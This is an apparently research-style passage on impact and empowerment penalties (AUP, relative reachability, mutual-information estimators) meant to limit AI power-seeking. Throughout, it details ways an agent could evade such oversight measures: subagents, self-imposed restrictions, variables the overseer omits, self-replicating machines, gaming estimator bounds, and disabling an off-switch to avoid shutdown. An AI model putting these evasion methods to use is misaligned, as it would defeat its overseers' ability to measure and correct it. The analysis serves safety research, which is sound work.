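An overseer would therefore have to know how fast errors grow in the system the agent might control, and how bad large errors would be. Engineers often know this for a particular machine or power grid, but they can't put it into one figure that covers every use of the link. Sahai and Mitter write that "no single number can adequately summarize the channel". The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* describes the requirement for systems with several unstable variables as a region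 of rates, with a separate reliability target for each stream of messages.

### Control beyond the horizon

Empowerment also depends on how many steps the overseer looks ahead. Suppose a robot is at the dead end of a corridor, six steps from a control room where it could flip any one of 1,024 switches. In five steps it can reach 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. In six steps it can reach 7 cells, or 2.81 bits. In seven steps it can also flip a switch, which brings the total to 1,031 outcomes and more than triples the score, to 10.01 bits.

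A robot penalised for its five-step empowerment can wait at the dead end indefinitely at the lower penalty per step. The penalty jumps only when the robot comes within four steps of the room. If it then goes straight in and flips a switch, it receives the higher penalty for five steps, no matter how long it had the option of going in and flipping one.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* objects that measuring empowerment over a fixed horizon ignores the agent's discount rate, which determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. It also finds that the result can depend on whether the horizon is odd or even. Suppose a shuttle can go left or right from a central station and must return on the next step. It has two possible positions after one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but after two steps it is always back at the station. An overseer who computes two-step empowerment there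 gets zero, even if a great deal depends on which way the shuttle goes. As a possible repair, the paper suggests looking at the whole trajectory instead of the final state. Turner and his co-authors prefer their own measure of power, which averages how well the agent could do over many reward functions and gives later rewards less weight. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also presents that measure as the better of the two.

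A delayed effect can escape measurement only if the description of the state leaves out whatever carries the effect. Suppose a robot can set a timer within the next five steps, and an alarm will then go off at step 20. If the state includes the timer, the robot's choice already affects the state at step 5, so the five-step calculation counts it. More generally, if the description of the state is complete, the first five actions can affect later states only through the state at step 5, so later states can't contain more information about those actions than that state does.

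If the overseer can't observe the carrier, it can look later. Capdepuy distinguishes the number of actions in the calculation from the number of later states, and Abel and colleagues allow any window of actions and any window of observations, whether or not they overlap. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) treats the length of the action sequence, the waiting time and the length of the observation as separate choices. An overseer who knew that parcels take 20 steps to arrive could leave 20 steps between the actions and the observations. But the agent may be the only one who knows the delay, and a longer wait gives unrelated events more time to add noise to the result.

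### Variables missing from the state

However long the overseer waits, it can miss an effect because its description of the state leaves that effect out. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make the choice of what to include explicit for continuous systems. They multiply the full state $X_t$ by a matrix $C$, which they call a sensor, and compute the capacity from the agent's actions to $Y_t=CX_t$. The calculation leaves out anything that $C$ multiplies by zero.

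Shah and colleagues gave 125 simulated agents, similar to birds in a flock, the aim of maximising their own empowerment. The agents formed two bands that headed in opposite directions. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that maximised the number of different views they might see moved together as one flock. Shah and colleagues cite this contrast as a sign that the precise choice of sensor matters, although the two models also differed in other ways.

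An agent can keep control without penalty over a variable that the overseer's model omits. Suppose a robot can independently set the position of a crate and the pressure in a tank, with 3.33 bits of capacity over each, but the overseer's model includes only the crate. The overseer then measures 3.33 bits instead of 6.66. If the robot jams its crate-pushing arm, the measurement falls to zero, but the robot keeps its control over the tank. The omitted variable could also be inside another computer system to which the robot has handed some of its control.

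An overseer who lists every variable can still miss the robot's control by checking them one at a time. Suppose the overseer can now see the once-secret coin's result as one variable and the switch's position as another. The robot's command has no effect on the coin, and the switch's position on its own looks random, so each variable alone has a capacity of zero. The overseer finds the robot's 1 bit of control only by measuring the two together. A complete check of 100 two-valued variables would have to consider them all jointly, with about $10^{30}$ possible states. An overseer has to leave out most of that detail, and can't always tell in advance which details the agent will be able to use.

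## Self-imposed restrictions and control handed to another system

Even an overseer with a complete model of the world would have a problem, because empowerment and similar measures depend on what the agent could do in the future, and the agent can often change that without changing what will happen. It can block off options it never meant to use, or build another system to carry out its plan and then do nothing itself.

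Alignment researchers examined both possibilities around 2020 in a debate about attainable utility preservation (AUP). They relied on arguments and small constructed worlds, and none reported a trained agent that discovered these tricks by itself.

### How AUP works

For a reward function $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues $R_i$ as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues have the designer choose $N$ auxiliary reward functions and one action, written $\varnothing$, that counts as doing nothing. The agent then maximises

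$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the penalty, and the denominator keeps it from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. An action lowers the agent's score if it makes the agent much more or much less able to pursue the auxiliary goals. These goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small grid worlds as few as five prevented side effects such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

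The formula compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which Turner and colleagues call the *stepwise inaction baseline*. They also tested two other baselines. The first is the starting state, which leads the agent to stop other things from changing too. In one test, it blocked a moving pallet unrelated to its task. The second, the *inaction baseline*, is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems and never penalizes an agent for doing nothing.

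A one-step comparison can miss a large gain in power. Suppose a robot will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the unscaled penalty is only 1, even though the robot would have been shut down if it had kept doing nothing. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results at the end. In their experiments, the agent with these simulated *rollouts* left the switch alone, while the agent without them disabled it unless $\lambda$ was above 1.

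### A robot that builds another robot

In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The robot receives a reward of 1 when any robot stands on the button. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. This ability represents becoming very powerful, so the designer wants to discourage the robot from gaining it.

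The designer therefore uses a single large auxiliary reward, $\Omega$, for standing on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting. The button does nothing else. The designer includes it because the robot's ability to reach it shows how close the robot is to gaining power.

If the nearest teleporter is $k$ moves away, the red button is worth $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$ to a robot that goes straight for it, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The penalty is $\Omega(\gamma^k-\gamma^{k+1})$ for a step towards the teleporter and $\Omega(\gamma^{k+1}-\gamma^{k+2})$ for a step away. (Armstrong leaves out the scaling.) The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. If $\Omega=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty is 8.1 for a step closer and 7.3 for a step away, while the blue button is worth at most 1. So the penalty works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves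 from the nearest teleporter, without ever becoming powerful.

Now suppose the robot can assemble a second robot, or *subagent*, from parts lying nearby. While the first robot builds, it stays two moves from the teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself. The auxiliary value doesn't change, so the penalty is zero.

Switching on the subagent could change that value, since a powerful helper might carry the robot to the red button, or a hostile one might block its way. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, solves this with a program that makes the subagent do nothing for two turns and then act freely. The robot could have reached the button in those two turns, so activating the subagent incurs no penalty either.

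After that, the first robot does nothing forever, which is also the baseline action, so its penalty is zero by definition. The subagent takes a teleporter to the blue button, and the first robot collects its reward. The scheme is worthwhile as long as walking to the button would have taken three turns longer than building the subagent.

The penalty misses all this because $Q_i$ describes what would happen if the *first* robot started to pursue the red button. The subagent's ability to reach the button doesn't enter the formula. Naiff and Goel (2023) call measures of this kind *indexical* in *Low-impact agency*, because they refer to one particular agent.

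Adding a term for the subagent would require defining a subagent. Armstrong points out that the thing moving past the red button might be a rolling boulder, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder would do if it wanted to press the button. In his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he calls defining a subagent in general a tricky unsolved problem and suspects that it has no solution. More recent work on shutdown has avoided the question. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that building an agent that accepts correction is of little use if the agent then replaces itself with one that doesn't, but its formal treatment assumes that the designer already knows which actions create such successors.

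### A device that watches for the wrong goal

The same trick works without a second robot. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Turner considered a very capable agent whose auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. That is a reasonable proxy for power, since resources and safety from shutdown both help the agent stay on. But the agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and steps in only if the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, in which case the machine would limit it to the survival prospects it had at the start. The agent could then gain any amount of power for its real goal without changing its measured ability to survive.

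Turner proposed using the agent's own reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward. A machine that limited the agent's ability to pursue $R$ would then limit the agent too, because the penalty would cover the agent's own goal. An agent usually wants power in order to do better at $R$, so penalizing it for becoming better at $R$ should remove the motive for seeking power. Turner also dropped the penalty for immediate reward and for losses in ability, and rescaled the remaining penalty by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step. In the off-switch test, the new version accepted shutdown at any $\lambda$ above 0.125, while the simplest version needed a $\lambda$ above 1.

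Armstrong replied that the agent could still build a subagent without penalty. Suppose construction takes $N$ turns. The agent programs the subagent so that, if it is finished on time, it holds itself and the agent back for one turn and then maximises $R$. If it is finished one turn late, it maximises $R$ immediately. Either way, it starts maximising $R$ on turn $N+2$. At each turn of construction, continuing to build therefore has the same value as doing nothing, so the penalty, which is the difference between the two values, is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and avoids all later penalties as before.

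Armstrong later argued more generally that an agent able to add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions can redefine its measured power. His example is a robot that must pass close to a red button to reach the blue one. The penalty applies because the robot could turn aside and press the red button. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button to the blue one without becoming more able to press the red one.

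Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He still expected a solution, mainly because critics had repeatedly called some flaw in the method fatal, and it had then turned out to be a design choice that someone could change. He acknowledged that this problem had survived all his other improvements, which he considered some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder.

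That seems a fair reason not to give up on AUP, but a weak reason to rely on it. The earlier flaws came from particular choices of baseline or auxiliary reward, whereas Armstrong's argument applies to any penalty on what the agent could do later. Turner says in the introduction to his 2022 thesis that he does not present a way to reliably prevent AI agents from seeking power.

### Penalising gains, losses or both

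AUP penalises gains and losses in ability alike. An older measure, *relative reachability*, penalises only losses. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors define it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* as the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(\rho(s'_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

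Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline, $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(x;y)$ is 1 if $x = y$ and gets smaller the longer the agent would take to get from $x$ to $y$.

Armstrong proved that subagents affect the two kinds of penalty differently. Let $b$ be the baseline value of some auxiliary goal. Let $V_1$ be the best the agent could do at that goal while the subagent follows its program, and $V_2$ the best the pair could do if both of them pursued it. $V_2$ is at least as large as $V_1$. For a penalty on losses, then,

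$$\max(b-V_2,0)\le\max(b-V_1,0),$$

so an agent that keeps its own penalty low also keeps the pair from becoming too weak. For a penalty on gains the inequality is reversed, and the agent's penalty can be zero even if the pair has become enormously powerful.

| Penalty applies to | Agent that disables itself | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Gains only | No penalty | Can gain power without penalty |
| Losses only | Penalised | Can't hide a loss of ability |
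| Both | Penalised | Can gain power if it keeps the agent's measured ability steady |

The table assumes a comparison with a world where the agent never acted. With the stepwise baseline, no penalty of any kind applies once the subagent exists and the agent stops moving.

Some limits remain under the inaction baseline. If the subagent were about to press the red button itself, the first robot could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so its penalty would rise. The penalty therefore keeps the pair from pressing the button but lets the subagent stand next to it. Armstrong describes this as a shift from "don't have the power to do it" to "don't do it".

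A two-sided penalty discourages an agent from damaging its own controls. Suppose the one-switch robot has two auxiliary rewards, one for the switch being on at the next step and one for it being off. With a perfect switch, it can get 1 under either reward. If it loosens the switch until it fails 10% of the time, both values fall to 0.9 and the scaled AUP penalty is $0.2/2=0.1$. An empowerment penalty would be 0.47 bits smaller at every step.

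However, a subagent can cancel the loss. In the corridor, a subagent could dismantle the first robot but promise to carry it to the red button two turns after it asks. The robot never asks, but it could still reach the button as quickly as before, so its measured ability is unchanged. One reader of Armstrong's appendix objected that building something that will weaken you should itself incur a large penalty, unless the weakening is reversible. That is true of a subagent that simply cripples its maker, but one that would obey in circumstances that never arise avoids the objection, at least on paper.

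Armstrong compares a two-sided penalty to a rule about the amount of cash in your pocket. You can obey it by spending whatever you get while keeping a bank card, so you can always withdraw more. He admits that with many auxiliary rewards the agent would have to satisfy many such constraints at once. He expects a capable agent to manage it, and notes that the subagent only has to bring the penalty below what the agent would otherwise incur, not to zero.

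One-sided penalties have a different problem, because they don't discourage an agent from escaping shutdown. When Krakovna and her co-authors tested the off-switch world with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. Escaping shutdown counts as a gain because shutdown removes nearly all of an agent's abilities. The researchers point out that the two-sided penalty also discourages improvements the designer would want. Naiff and Goel add that a penalty on losses does little to limit a powerful agent, which can make large changes to the world while keeping its old options open.

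Krakovna and her co-authors give the example of a robot that swaps the sushi on a restaurant's conveyor belt for a vase. A penalty on *reductions* in empowerment could miss this swap, because the number of states the robot can reach can stay the same. By the same reasoning, a robot could give up control of nine desk lamps and take control of nine substations without changing its empowerment in bits. A penalty on both increases and reductions in empowerment would miss this too.

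### What counts as doing nothing

A two-sided penalty needs a baseline, and the existing ones all have problems. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the baseline is a crash. They also criticise rollouts in which the agent takes one action and then does nothing, because an agent that jumps could never plan its landing.

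The stepwise baseline works especially badly for effects that continue by themselves. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open its front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline. But that baseline brings back the problem of the robot that rescues a vase and then returns it to the conveyor belt, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

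The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down could take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of the original AUP: the designer has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their method adjusts $\lambda$ during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. It also replaces the agent's attainable values with scores from outside overseers, so the subagent trick wouldn't automatically work against it. The overseers would still have to notice what the agent was building.

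### Launched processes and empowerment

A basic empowerment penalty has no baseline and applies to the agent's current empowerment in bits. Losing options always lowers the penalty, as with a penalty on gains alone. Armstrong's argument should therefore carry over, but the extension below is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Turner's watching machine would work less well against an empowerment penalty than against AUP. AUP measures how well the agent could pursue particular goals, so the machine can lower the measurement by interfering only with those goals. Empowerment counts options regardless of what they are for, so the agent has to remove the options themselves to lower it.

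However, the agent may lose very little that it needs. Suppose a robot has a panel of 1,024 buttons and ten steps in which to press them, and each sequence leads to a different result. Its ten-step empowerment is 100 bits. It wants to carry out one particular sequence, so it fits an interlock that permanently locks the panel at the first wrong button, before that button has any effect. The robot can then choose only how far through the plan to go, which leaves 11 possible results, or about 3.5 bits. It has given up more than 96% of its empowerment and can still complete its plan with certainty. Because it has really given up control over everything else, this is the exception for an agent with a single fixed goal, but here the robot has created the exception itself.

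A robot can give up more of its own control if it builds a subagent. In the earlier example, the robot wants to disable an alarm but doesn't know which of 1,024 rooms contains the control box. If it can enter any room in one step, it has 10 bits of one-step empowerment. Searching the rooms one by one takes about 512 steps on average, so the penalty adds up to more than 5,000 bits. If the robot instead spends ten steps building a second robot, programs it to search the rooms, and then locks itself in a cupboard permanently, its total penalty is about 100 bits, 98% less, and the second robot still disables the alarm. The penalty falls because it covers only the first robot, while the second is now the one that can enter any room.

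This works only if the first robot can no longer steer the second. If it keeps a radio that can send the second robot to any room, the radio alone gives it 10 bits of empowerment. Armstrong found that under AUP, too, the subagent's power would count as the first robot's own if the first robot could shout "go south" and the subagent would obey. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want therefore can't hand over all control, because it needs those bits to give instructions later. Handing over control also prevents the agent from correcting the subagent's mistakes, though an agent that trusted its own design would mind this less.

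In one respect, empowerment is harder to evade than AUP. An agent can keep an AUP measurement at whatever level it wants by using a subagent that obeys orders after a delay. Empowerment counts the agent's choice of order immediately if the overseer's description of the state includes the subagent's memory, because the order changes that memory when it arrives. The delay hides the choice only if the description omits the memory.

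The launched process needn't be intelligent. Suppose a robot can start a machine that builds one copy of itself a day, and each copy does the same. If the robot keeps a remote control that stops them, it has 1 bit of empowerment each day. If it throws the remote control away, it has none, and after 20 days there are about a million machines. The robot's penalty for the original choice between starting the machine and leaving it alone is at most 1 bit, the same limit as for a machine that never copies itself.

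The overseer's number is correct, because the robot's control gap after the launch is zero by the definition used for the one-switch robot. As with the destroyed vase, the designer objects to the act that lowered the number. But here the damage continues after the act, because the machines keep multiplying, and the robot has been rewarded for throwing away the only thing that could stop them.

Naiff and Goel see subagents as a symptom of a wider problem, since an agent could also persuade a person to do its bidding. The size of an empowerment penalty would again depend on timing. A person who will follow whatever instruction the agent sends next adds to the agent's empowerment, but a person who has already been talked into doing one particular thing and has stopped listening does not.

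## Estimating capacity from limited data

In most of the earlier examples, the probability of each outcome given each action was known. An overseer of a real system would have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of trials, so measured empowerment could be wrong even if the overseer's list of variables were complete. For a penalty, it matters whether the estimate is too high or too low, and whether the agent can influence the error.

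### Three ways to estimate

In the simplest method, the overseer tries each action many times, records how often each outcome follows, and runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the resulting table. This works well for the one-switch robot, since a thousand trials of each command would usually give an estimated error rate within one or two percentage points of the true rate.

Estimating mutual information by counting how often each result follows each action works badly when there are many actions and few trials. Suppose a panel has 1,024 buttons that aren't connected to anything, next to a display that shows one of 1,024 numbers at random. If the overseer presses each button once, each button seems to produce a fixed number. Counting then gives about 9.2 bits of mutual information, although the true figure is zero.

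Using a learned model reduces this problem, on the assumption that similar actions have similar effects. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) represents the next state as a bell-shaped distribution and uses neural networks to compute its centre and width from the current state and action. It also replaces Blahut–Arimoto with a faster approximation, because the original was too slow for a robot to run while operating. The only test was on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. When the model is learned from data, even a perfect calculation gives the capacity of the model rather than of the real environment, and the model may have smoothed away the effect of the one button that does something unusual.

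Neural lower bounds don't require a model of the channel. The overseer trains a network, called a *critic*, to give a score $T(a,s')$ to each pair of an action and an outcome. Real pairs come from the same trial, while shuffled pairs combine an action from one trial with an outcome from another. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives, in nats,

$$I(A;S')\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[e^{T}\bigr].$$

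The two sides are equal if $T$ is the logarithm of how much more common each pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. Training raises the right-hand side towards the true value, which is how the estimator MINE works.

*InfoNCE*, the approach behind EELMA, processes the data in batches of $K$ trials:

$$I(A;S')\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{T(a_i,s'_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(a_i,s'_j)}}\right].$$

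The sum in the denominator includes the term in the numerator, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the InfoNCE estimate can't exceed $\log K$. With 128 trials per batch, the maximum is 7 bits. An agent that can enter any of 1,024 rooms has 10 bits of empowerment, and one that can enter any of a million has about 20, but the estimate would be at most 7 bits for either.

These estimates apply to whichever actions are in the data. If the overseer searches for the maximising action distribution and misses it, the estimate of capacity falls further below the true value.

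### What a million samples can guarantee

Larger batches raise InfoNCE's ceiling, but McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every guaranteed lower bound has a similar limit. Suppose a method takes $N$ independent samples and returns a number that is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. Then for $N\ge 50$, again whatever the distribution, the number it returns is at most

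$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

at least 96% of the time. A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits. The robot with 1,024 buttons and ten steps had 100 bits, and an overseer would need to watch at least 90 trillion ten-step runs to guarantee a figure that high.

Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. The proof starts with any distribution, its outcomes sorted from most to least likely, and constructs a look-alike with low entropy. The look-alike keeps the probabilities of the first $kN^2$ outcomes, where $k$ is a constant, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$ outcomes. It has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)=2\ln N+\ln 2k$.

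Each outcome in the altered part is so unlikely that $N$ samples will hardly ever contain the same one twice. By the birthday bound, the chance of a repeat is at most about $1/(2k)$. Without repeats, the method can't tell the two distributions apart, because every sampled outcome appears once under both. It must return a low number for the look-alike, whose entropy is low, so it must usually return a low number for the original too. With $k=34$, the chance of a repeat is about 1.5% and $\ln 2k$ is 4.2, which the theorem rounds up to 5.

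Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, give a related limit of $\ln N$ for estimating a KL divergence from two sets of $N$ samples. They conclude that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information.

The theorem limits what an estimator can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos also tested an estimator that fits one model to the outcomes alone and another to the outcomes given the inputs, then subtracts the second model's entropy from the first's. On Gaussian data with a true value of 106 nats, it returned 104, while MINE returned 35 and InfoNCE returned 4.85, which is $\ln 128$. But this estimator guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound. The researchers also tuned each method's settings to bring its estimate as close as possible to the known true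 value, so the results overstate how accurate the methods would be when the true value is unknown.

### Actions that no one has tried

Estimating capacity is difficult partly because samples can miss rare events that matter. McAllester and Stratos's *outlier risk lemma* states that if an event has probability $1/N$ or less, then $N$ samples (for $N\ge2$) have at least a $1/4$ chance of missing it. If the event's probability is exactly $1/N$, the chance of missing it is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches about 37% as $N$ grows.

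For example, suppose a vault has a keypad with two keys and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences. An overseer who doesn't know the code tries a million of them at random and records whether the vault opens. There is a 39% chance that it never does. The data are then the same as for a vault that can't open, so every estimator should return zero. But a robot that knows the code has 1 bit of capacity over the vault and a control gap of 1.

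Finding the code once isn't enough to estimate the capacity. Under random typing, the mutual information between the keys and the vault is only about 0.00002 bits, because the code comes up so rarely. The capacity is 1 bit, because the distribution that maximises mutual information uses the code half the time. To find that distribution, the overseer would have to notice the single success and test that sequence again.

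More trials would eventually reveal the code, unlike the secret coin, which no number of trials on commands and positions could reveal. But each extra press the lock requires doubles the number of possible sequences, so if the robot can change the lock to require 40 presses, a million random trials have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the code.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) includes a less extreme version of this problem in a test called the Rare Event Channel. A single symbol dominates both the input and the output, and most of the information is in the remaining cases. A robot that usually does nothing and occasionally uses a wide range of actions would produce similar data. With 10,000 samples and a true mutual information of 10 nats, all seven estimators were wrong by 3.6 to 6.9 nats.

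### Lower bounds are unsafe to minimise

Researchers developed most neural estimators of mutual information for tasks that aim to increase it, and a lower bound suits those tasks. If a designer trains a robot to increase a valid lower bound and the bound reaches 5 bits, the true mutual information is at least 5 bits.

A penalty gives the robot a reason to lower the estimate. Because the estimate is a lower bound, it equals the true value minus a gap. The robot can lower it by reducing the true value, which is what the designer wants, or by widening the gap. If the estimate falls from 5 bits to 1, the overseer can't tell from the number which happened. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, make the same objection to using lower bounds to minimise mutual information.

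One way to widen the gap is to change the form in which an action's effects appear. An invertible transformation of the outcome, such as a code that anyone could undo, leaves the true mutual information unchanged but can make the relationship much harder for a critic to learn. Foresti and colleagues applied transformations of this kind to correlated Gaussian data. When the true value was 5 nats, InfoNCE's average error was 0.30 nats on ordinary Gaussian data and 3.19 nats after a transformation that bent the data into an S-shaped sheet. They also found that neural estimators failed completely on raw photographs from a standard image collection but were almost exact after another network had compressed the photographs.

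Spreading the same information over more variables can also lower the estimate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that InfoNCE recovered 4 bits when 10 underlying variables carried them. When 500 variables carried the same 4 bits, at about 0.008 bits each, the estimate stayed far below 4 even with around 100,000 samples. A penalised robot could therefore lower its estimated empowerment by replacing one strong means of control with hundreds of weak ones that add up to the same influence.

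A robot can also exploit InfoNCE's ceiling. Ozair and colleagues observe that such methods often learn to track only a few objects in a video, because a few are enough to tell the real next frame from the decoys. Suppose a robot's control of seven desk lamps already brings the InfoNCE estimate to its 7-bit ceiling. The robot can then take over any number of electrical substations without raising its penalty, and learning about the substations would not improve the critic's training objective.

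### Upper bounds and what they require

An upper bound would fix the direction of the error, since a penalised agent that pushed a valid upper bound down to 1 bit would have at most 1 bit. Cheng and colleagues propose one called CLUB:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[\log p(s'\mid a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[\log p(s'\mid a)\bigr].$$

CLUB measures how much better the channel's probabilities fit real pairs than shuffled ones. If those probabilities are correct, CLUB is never below the mutual information.

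CLUB can be far above the true mutual information. For a one-switch robot that gives its two commands equally often and has error rate $e$, CLUB equals $(\tfrac12-e)\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}$. At an error rate of 10%, that is 1.27 bits, compared with a true value of 0.53. For a perfect switch it is infinite, because some shuffled pairs of command and outcome are impossible. A CLUB penalty would therefore give the robot an even stronger reason to make a reliable switch slightly unreliable than a penalty on the true value would.

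If the overseer doesn't know the true probabilities, a neural network has to learn an approximation $q(s'\mid a)$, and CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues prove that it is still an upper bound if the learned joint distribution is closer, in KL divergence, to the real pairs than to the shuffled ones. If that condition fails but $q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true channel in KL divergence, the estimate is wrong by less than $\varepsilon$.

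Both conditions depend on a good approximation. If $q$ gives both switch positions a probability of one half whatever the command, the two terms in CLUB cancel and the estimate is zero, even for a perfect switch. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) minimises the learned version of CLUB, and its appendix contains an attempted proof that the bound holds for any approximation, but the switch is a counterexample.

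Like effective empowerment, CLUB covers only the actions the agent actually takes. For capacity, the overseer needs the *dual formula*:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\min_q\max_a D\bigl(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,q(s')\bigr).$$

Here $q$ is any reference distribution over outcomes. The earlier bounds on heavy-tailed harms and secret coins used one half of this formula, which is that the largest divergence from any fixed $q$ is at least the capacity. To see why, note that for any distribution over actions,

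$$I(A;S')=\mathbb{E}_a\bigl[D(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,q)\bigr]-D(p(s')\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is never negative, and an average can't exceed the largest value. *A near-optimal direct-sum theorem for communication complexity* (2020) includes a proof that the best choice of $q$ gives the capacity exactly. For the unreliable switch, the best $q$ gives each position a probability of one half, which makes the divergence $1-h(e)$ for both commands. If the overseer picks 60% and 40%, the bound for a perfect switch is 1.32 bits instead of 1.

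The dual formula suits a penalty because it takes the maximum over every available action, so the agent can't lower the penalty by behaving predictably. Another advantage is that a badly chosen $q$ only makes the penalty too high. Tsur and colleagues extend the bound to channels with feedback, so in principle it could also cover agents that react to what they see.

However, the formula needs a correct model of $p(s'\mid a)$ for every action. If the overseer wrongly models the vault as staying shut after every keypad sequence, it picks that outcome as $q$ and the bound is zero. Häger and Agrell (2022), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Capacity Upper Bounds*, estimate each divergence from samples with a neural network, without needing a model. Their results came close to the known capacity or the best known bounds on several simulated communication channels. But the network uses the Donsker–Varadhan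 inequality, which gives a lower bound on each divergence, so they warn that the final number isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on capacity. They could also test a grid of as few as 15 inputs because their channels' outputs change smoothly with the input, but a similar grid of keypad sequences would almost certainly miss the code.

One upper bound, the entropy of the outcome, can itself be bounded from above without exponentially many samples, as McAllester and Stratos show. The overseer picks any model $q$ of the outcomes and averages $-\ln q(s')$ over the samples. If the model never gives an outcome a probability below $e^{-20}$, the average over a million samples is within 0.03 nats of its expected value with 99% confidence. Used as a penalty, though, this bound would count everything unpredictable against the agent, including the weather, and would still not account for actions missing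 from the data.

### Where the estimators are reliable

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators and concluded that there is "no universal winner". The table gives some of their average estimates for correlated Gaussian data, in nats. KSG is an older method based on the distances between neighbouring data points. MINDE-C trains a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, to predict one variable with and without the other.

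| Estimator | Truth 2, 100,000 samples | Truth 8, 100,000 samples | Truth 128, 100,000 samples | Truth 8, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 2.00 | 7.38 | 4.95 | 3.35 |
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 5.09 |
| MINE | 1.98 | 6.66 | 9.51 | 6.22 |
| MINDE-C | 1.97 | 7.81 | 99.58 | 360.22 |

All four estimates are accurate to within about 10% at 2 nats, where each variable is a single number. At 128 nats, where each variable has 64 components, three of them are more than 90% too low. InfoNCE's 6.24 is $\ln 512$, the highest value it can give with a batch of 512.

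MINDE-C does much better at 128 nats, but with 100 samples its estimate is 45 times the true value of 8 nats. It needs about 10,000 samples to get close. An overseer who used it with too little data would penalise a robot for control it didn't have, and the robot could reduce this penalty just by producing more data.

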